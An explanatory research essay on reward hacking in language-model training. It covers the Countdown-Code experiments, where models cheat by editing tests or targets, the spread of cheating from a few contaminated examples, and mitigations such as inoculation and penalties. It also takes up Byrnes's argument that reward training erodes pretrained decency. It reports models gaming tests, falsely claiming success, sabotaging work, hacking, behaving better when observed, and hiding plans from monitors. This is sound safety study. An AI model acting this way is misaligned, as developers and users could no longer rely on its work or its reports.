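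Azarbal has also described a method called recontextualisation, which reverses the procedure. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the trainer then reinforces those answers as if they had followed a more tolerant prompt. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. Unlike inoculation, this doesn't encourage more cheating while the model is generating answers for training. One possible drawback is that the model no longer trains on answers it would have given to the training prompt, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers is what keeps it close to its starting point.

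### Whether the model finds the flaw

A reward for cheating has no direct effect on a model that never cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple environment for studying where the first cheats come from. The model must combine all the numbers it is given to make a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. One file contains the problem and another contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test accept any answer. A separate check, which training never uses, records whether the model solved the original problem.

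Eight models trained on the flawed reward, and only two learned to cheat. The other six became better at arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the honest models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reward training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2 percent of these turned out to be cheats. Those few were enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B start cheating within 100 steps of reward training, and both cheated more than 96 percent of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size and had imitated the same solutions, hardly cheated.

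Reward training samples so many answers that even a 1.2 percent rate of cheating can matter. At that rate, a group of eight answers has about a 9 percent chance of containing a cheat, so about three groups in a batch of 32 would contain one. Each cheat earns full reward. Khalifa and colleagues don't know why the same examples had so little effect on Llama, but they suggest that differences in its earlier training may explain it.

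Llama models can also learn to cheat, so the contrast doesn't show that they are honest in general. When Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller set of examples and raised the share of cheats in it to between 5 and 20 percent, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B learned to cheat when a prompt described the tricks, as the table of acknowledgements implies. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), pretrained Qwen, OLMo and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all ended with cheating rates between 45 and 50 percent, while a Qwen model with 1.5 billion reached only 8 percent. The starting model affects whether a given flaw is exploited after training, but a model that doesn't exploit that flaw may still exploit others.

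Gupta and Joshi's survey gives a more general rule. In controlled arithmetic tasks, the damage from a faulty checker grew with the product of how often the model already produced answers that fooled the checker and how much reward it gained from them. The policy gradient formula predicts the same relationship. A flaw that worked only half the time did no lasting harm, because it earned too little reward compared with a correct answer. Chance also matters. In one experiment with a language model as the judge, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

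Earlier training also affects which of two equally rewarded cheats a model learns. The Qwen model that had imitated o4-mini almost always disabled the test. A smaller Qwen model that had found its own way to cheat always changed the target to a number it could reach.

Models also cheated on other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3 to 38 percent after training on the arithmetic game. This model had disabled the test in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval it cheated by writing answers into its programs to satisfy the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues take the change of method as a sign that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, not just one trick. An AI monitor decided which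 solutions were cheats and agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, but monitor error is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

### When the rewarded behaviour is itself the harm

Once a model has found a cheat that earns reward, the reward can determine whether it cheats in that environment almost regardless of the character it started with. In Wang and Huang's terms, the reward share for that behaviour is close to 1. What the model does elsewhere depends much more on its earlier training and on how the prompt described the task. A reward can therefore be a maximally high-powered incentive for the behaviour it scores without determining whether the model goes on to commit sabotage, cheat in other programs, or do neither.

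This helps little if the scored behaviour is already dangerous. An inoculated model that fakes 99 percent of its tests hasn't learned to write working programs, however well it behaves in conversation. In Countdown-Code, some models that could solve the problems stopped solving them once cheating was rewarded. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes reward hacking as apparently the first potentially serious kind of misalignment anyone has seen, and cites a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that breaks into someone's computers to complete a task does the victim just as much harm if it has no wider malice.

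Audits may also miss such behaviour. After several cybersecurity incidents with its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It could not find a single cause and has since added tests such as a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Preventing the scored behaviour requires changing either the reward or what the model knows when reward training begins. Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the Qwen model that had cheated most. Removing the cheats, which made up 1.2 percent of the imitation data, kept cheating near zero throughout reward training, and honest success reached about 78 percent, the best result of any method. Strictly forbidding the model to edit the tests also stopped the cheating, but honest success fell to zero. Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the permission,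 though honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered.

Penalising cheats during training worked better than the prompts. In the harshest version, an honest solution received a reward of 1, a cheat 0.25 and a failure 0. If a group of four answers receives 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, the average is 0.375, so GRPO makes both cheats less likely. But if the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO reinforces the cheat as strongly as it would an honest success, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. The penalty works only where the model sometimes succeeds honestly, so it has no effect on an impossible task. The trainer also has to recognise the cheat. Every cheat in this game alters a file, so a simple comparison with the original catches it, but that comparison would miss a program that special-cases a wrong test.

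## Whether more reward training wears away the starting character

Developers can correct a faulty reward or filter cheats out of a data set, but each fix covers only one environment, and companies keep adding more reward training. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that enough reward training would remove whatever decency a model got from pretraining.

### The argument from dilution

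In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) points out that random actions almost never build a company or produce a scientific theory. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) An AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does it. The other is consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants.

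A model that imitates ordinary people is not ruthless by default, because most people aren't. A model that searches for actions with the best outcomes lacks this protection. If honesty matters only through its effect on the score, the model's aversion to lying turns into an aversion to getting caught.

Byrnes credits the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, and from this infers two possible futures. In the first, language models keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond what people have written, and another kind of AI overtakes them by optimizing for outcomes. In the second, someone gets language models far beyond human writing by making them optimize for outcomes too. Byrnes expects the first, but thinks both lead to a ruthless system unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

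In replies to readers, Byrnes describes this dilution through a thought experiment. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years, hoping to find new sciences inside, like those people have developed since 30,000 BC. The models would have to keep training on their own discoveries, and errors would accumulate unless a test of what works determined which ideas to keep. That test would supply a growing share of the models' total training, until almost nothing was left of the human text. Byrnes doubts that language models could do this at all, so he predicts dilution only if they could.

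*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a similar worry while accepting that post-training selects a character learned from text. A robot run by today's Claude would not kick a baby out of its way to reach a coffee machine, because the character would not suggest it and would reject the idea if it came up. But no text describes how a kind superintelligence behaves, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate. The essay argues that long training on programming and mathematics would guide that extrapolation quite differently from the way growing up guides a person.

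One reader replied that the motives post-training had strengthened all along, including any bad ones, would mostly persist, and that no model would suddenly notice it had become superintelligent and start guessing how to behave. Another reader pointed out that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. Marks and colleagues, whose account of personas the essay adopts, worry that longer and more intensive post-training could make an assistant less like a character learned from text.

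### How much reward training there is

Companies rarely publish how they divide computing between the stages of training. When OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, reward training used so little computing that a developer could increase it at least tenfold before the total for all stages doubled. Outside observers later estimated that reward training used almost as much computing as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5.

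However, using the same amount of computing doesn't necessarily change the model by the same amount. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that reward training uses most of its computing to write answers and makes relatively few updates to the parameters.

Each update also relies on little information, as Toby Ord estimated in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, every token of text corrects the model's prediction, and late in the process each token supplies about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, and only after the whole answer. If the answer takes 10,000 tokens, pretraining offers 30,000 times as much information per token. If it takes a million, as a long task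 for an agent might, the ratio is 3 million. The reward supplies a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a task that the model completes 1 percent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* adds up the bits of information in the rewards for whole training runs. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million answers, which at one bit per answer is less than a megabyte. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining offered about 30 trillion bits. To test how much capacity a network needs to store what it learns from rewards, the company froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on with 3 million. The model learned mathematics as well as when all its parameters could change.

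These numbers are a serious problem for the view that reward training simply outweighs pretraining. But they limit how much information a network can get from the reward, and very little information can change a network's behaviour a great deal. Choosing between two characters that a model can already simulate takes one bit. Qwen's scores rose even with coin-toss rewards, which contained no information about mathematics.

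Byrnes's own illustration has the same weakness. It is a table of guesses about how likely a model is to answer a difficult proof question correctly after each stage of training. The last column converts each improvement into bits.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Training on human or AI preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
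| Training on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Measured this way, pretraining supplies 95 percent of the improvement, which fits Byrnes's view that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others. But a stage that contributes a few bits out of 164 can still reverse a disposition if it pushes against it. Raising a success rate from 1 to 30 percent multiplies the odds by about 42. If training pushed equally hard against a good habit that the model showed 95 percent of the time, the model would then show it 31 percent of the time. Byrnes adds that the rule of thumb may fail if training on checkable answers grows enough, and that concern about scheming should then grow too.

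### Few bits, narrowly aimed

Reward training often produces large gains within hundreds of updates, and sometimes within ten, which seems impossible if it provides so little information. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) offers an explanation and labels it speculative. Most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task, so it is noise for that task, whereas the single bit in a reward is entirely about whether the task succeeded. Training on that bit moves the parameters a short distance in a very precise direction, which greatly improves performance on the rewarded task and has little effect on other tasks beyond some minor damage. Millidge adds that this works only when pretraining has already brought the model close, and that a small movement of the parameters can still change a large model's behaviour a lot.

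If this is right, reward training does little to wear away a model's starting character. Ord also expects it to produce depth in the trained subjects without the breadth that came from pretraining, where each improvement on a subject the developers cared about came with thousands of other improvements. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found some support for this. Progress on three measures of ability accelerated at about the time developers began to use more reward training. A fourth measure, built from unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reward training has not focused on that kind of task. This is only one benchmark, and it measures skill, which may spread less easily than a habit such as cheating.

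The evidence on conduct is mixed. Further reward training made o3 side more with its grader, but in OpenAI's midtraining experiment it generally improved conduct in conversation. Dilution of the starting character alone would not explain both results.

### Pretraining is advancing too

Whether reward training takes up a growing share also depends on what happens to pretraining. The usual measure of pretraining is its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published this measure for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, which is close to Byrnes's view of where the abilities come from.

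Harnessing can account for much of the gain in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

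Since then pretraining has improved quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that this may be a one-time jump, in which two years of ordinary research took effect at once after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the company acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of text.

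Faster improvement in pretraining would slow any dilution of the starting character, but would not necessarily make that character better. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and predicting code well has little to do with kindness. Reward training can also support good character. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists being helpful, honest and harmless, along with science and programming, among the things Anthropic's models learn from reward training.

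Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. If Byrnes is right about dilution, limiting only pretraining could make models more capable but less decent.

### The mathematics of 2026

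Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that language models could not work things out far beyond the human data they learned from. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The attempt drew on decades of work by mathematicians and raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

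On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Two months earlier, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) also covers a dispute over how much the solution owed to a human mathematician's unpublished method.

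These results make it harder to hold both that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation and that imitation cannot go far beyond what people have written, as Byrnes does. If the proofs came mostly from pretraining, imitation can go much further than Byrnes allowed, and great achievements need not come with ruthlessness. gw guesses that the Navier–Stokes model shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, which would fit this explanation.

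If reward training produced language models' abilities, Byrnes was wrong about where those abilities come from, and his warning becomes more urgent because the models already depend on the kind of training he considers dangerous. But these models would also be the first real test of his prediction that such training leads to ruthlessness. In peralice's tests, Anthropic's newest public model cheated less than the company's other models, though it may behave better when a situation looks like a test. A system that lied whenever lying was advantageous would presumably do worse.

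Much of the credit may instead belong to search, which means making thousands of attempts and rejecting the failures. This kind of search optimizes for an outcome but doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't wear away the starting character unless the developer later trains on the results.

Byrnes can reply that none of this resembles the sealed box. Claude worked on a question that people had posed, using mathematics that people had developed, with a mathematician guiding it. To do the equivalent in the box, a model would have to invent linear algebra without ever having read any, then build further fields on it. Byrnes thinks language models can't do this because they cope badly with a large body of connected ideas that their parameters have never absorbed, and the 2026 proofs don't test that claim.

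### Traits that cost reward and traits that do not

The main reply to the dilution argument is that training weakens a character unevenly. It directly changes only behaviours that earn more or less reward than the alternatives, so a trait that never lowers the reward can survive a great deal of training.

Suppose a programming agent leaves pretraining with two good habits, each shown 95 percent of the time. It admits when its program fails the tests, and it leaves private messages alone when it comes across them. The reward comes from a careless grader, so falsely claiming success earns 0.2 more on average than admitting failure. Reading the messages doesn't affect the reward. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds of honest reporting fall by 0.2 per unit of training, while the log-odds of respecting privacy don't change.

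| Units of training | Admits failure | Respects privacy | Respects privacy, with a 10% side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 72% | 95% | 94% |
| 20 | 26% | 95% | 93% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 95% | 90% |

The last column allows for generalisation. The two habits share parameters, and the example assumes that a push against honesty moves respect for privacy a tenth as far. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) analyses such side effects as the influence of one update on the model's confidence in its answers to other problems. If the model gives answer y to prompt x and earns an advantage A, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by roughly

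ηA ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x)

where η is the learning rate. The product of the two gradients is large when both answers depend on the same parameters in the same way, and it can be positive or negative. Rewarding honest work could therefore strengthen decency elsewhere, just as rewarding cheating made Claude sabotage unrelated work. The side effect also fades once the model always claims success, because its answers then all earn the same and the updates stop. It starts again if developers add tasks on which there is still something to learn.

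Random drift is slow by comparison. If sampling noise moves the log-odds of respecting privacy up or down by about 0.1 in each unit, the probability of respecting privacy will typically be between 91 and 97 percent after 40 units. After 4,000 units, the typical range is from about 3 percent to almost 100. A neutral trait is therefore fairly safe in a training run of ordinary length, but nothing in the reward would stop it from drifting over the centuries that Byrnes imagines.

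Byrnes agrees that a reward cannot separate behaviours that score the same, and considers this dangerous. Suppose 60 percent of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably nice, 5 percent is nice only until betrayal becomes worthwhile, and 35 percent is rude or incoherent. Training on human approval removes the last group, and the other two become 92 and 8 percent of the total. Their ratio is still 12 to 1, which comes from the text that the model imitated. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that training on difficult tasks is different, because it rewards success by any means and so favours the treacherous behaviour. Better graders would reduce this effect, but Byrnes does not know whether they could eliminate it.

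Much therefore depends on how many traits still have no effect on reward as the tasks become more ambitious. An agent that fixes small bugs gains nothing from reading private messages, but one that has to win a contract for its user might gain a lot, and respecting privacy would then reduce its reward. Byrnes expects almost every scruple to reduce reward eventually, since an agent with nearly any goal could do better by secretly copying itself and gathering resources. That is plausible if training offers such options and rewards them. If a developer never rewards an agent for copying itself, and penalises the attempts it catches, training puts much less pressure on the agent's scruples.

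Some readers of Byrnes's essay proposed continuing character training throughout the other training. In the example above, suppose a fraction c of the tasks rewards admitting failure by 1 more than claiming success, while the rest still reward false claims of success by 0.2 more than admitting failure. Honesty then earns more reward on average when c is greater than 0.2(1 − c), so about one task in six is enough to stop the decline. But this calculation assumes the model behaves the same way on both kinds of task. If it can tell which tasks test its honesty, it can be honest on those and lie on the others.

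The same readers doubted that imitation and the pursuit of outcomes are the only ways to learn. People also learn from surprises, and they interpret new experience through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values. A model that checked its own progress against its character might do something similar. Byrnes answers that learning indefinitely requires some outside standard of what works, and that this standard will eventually replace whatever the learner began with.

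### The reward behind human decency

Most people do not become ruthless even though they learn from rewards all their lives, which seems to be an obvious counterexample to Byrnes. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he answers that human decency itself rests on an inborn reward, which he calls Approval Reward. The brain treats it as a reward when someone we are dealing with seems pleased with us, and as a punishment when they seem displeased. Byrnes thinks this also happens when we only imagine what a friend or someone we admire would think, perhaps thousands of times a day. That would explain why people take pride in following rules that nobody is there to enforce. Someone saving for a car, for instance, feels good about it well before the car arrives, because they are already proud of the plan.

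This changes the comparison with an employee on a flat wage. A contractor who does careful work that no homeowner can measure still gets a reward, which comes from the contractor's own brain and is renewed every day. A language model has learned to imitate such people, so it often acts as though it had this reward too, but nothing renews the habit unless its developers do so on purpose.

A developer could not supply the missing reward by pressing a button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects that to produce a robot that wants to be seen following them. In his account, Approval Reward avoids this problem because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as to what other people can observe. The nearest equivalent for a network would be a reward based on its internal activations, but training on that reward might teach the network to hide its plans from the measurement.

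Byrnes describes the brain circuit behind Approval Reward as a hypothesis, and nobody has built an AI with a working version. The idea also supports only a limited case against language models. Byrnes is confident that an agent trained from scratch on outcomes would lack any such reward unless programmers wrote it in. But Byrnes takes no side on whether the imitated version in language models will last as they become more powerful, partly because Byrnes doesn't expect them to reach that level.
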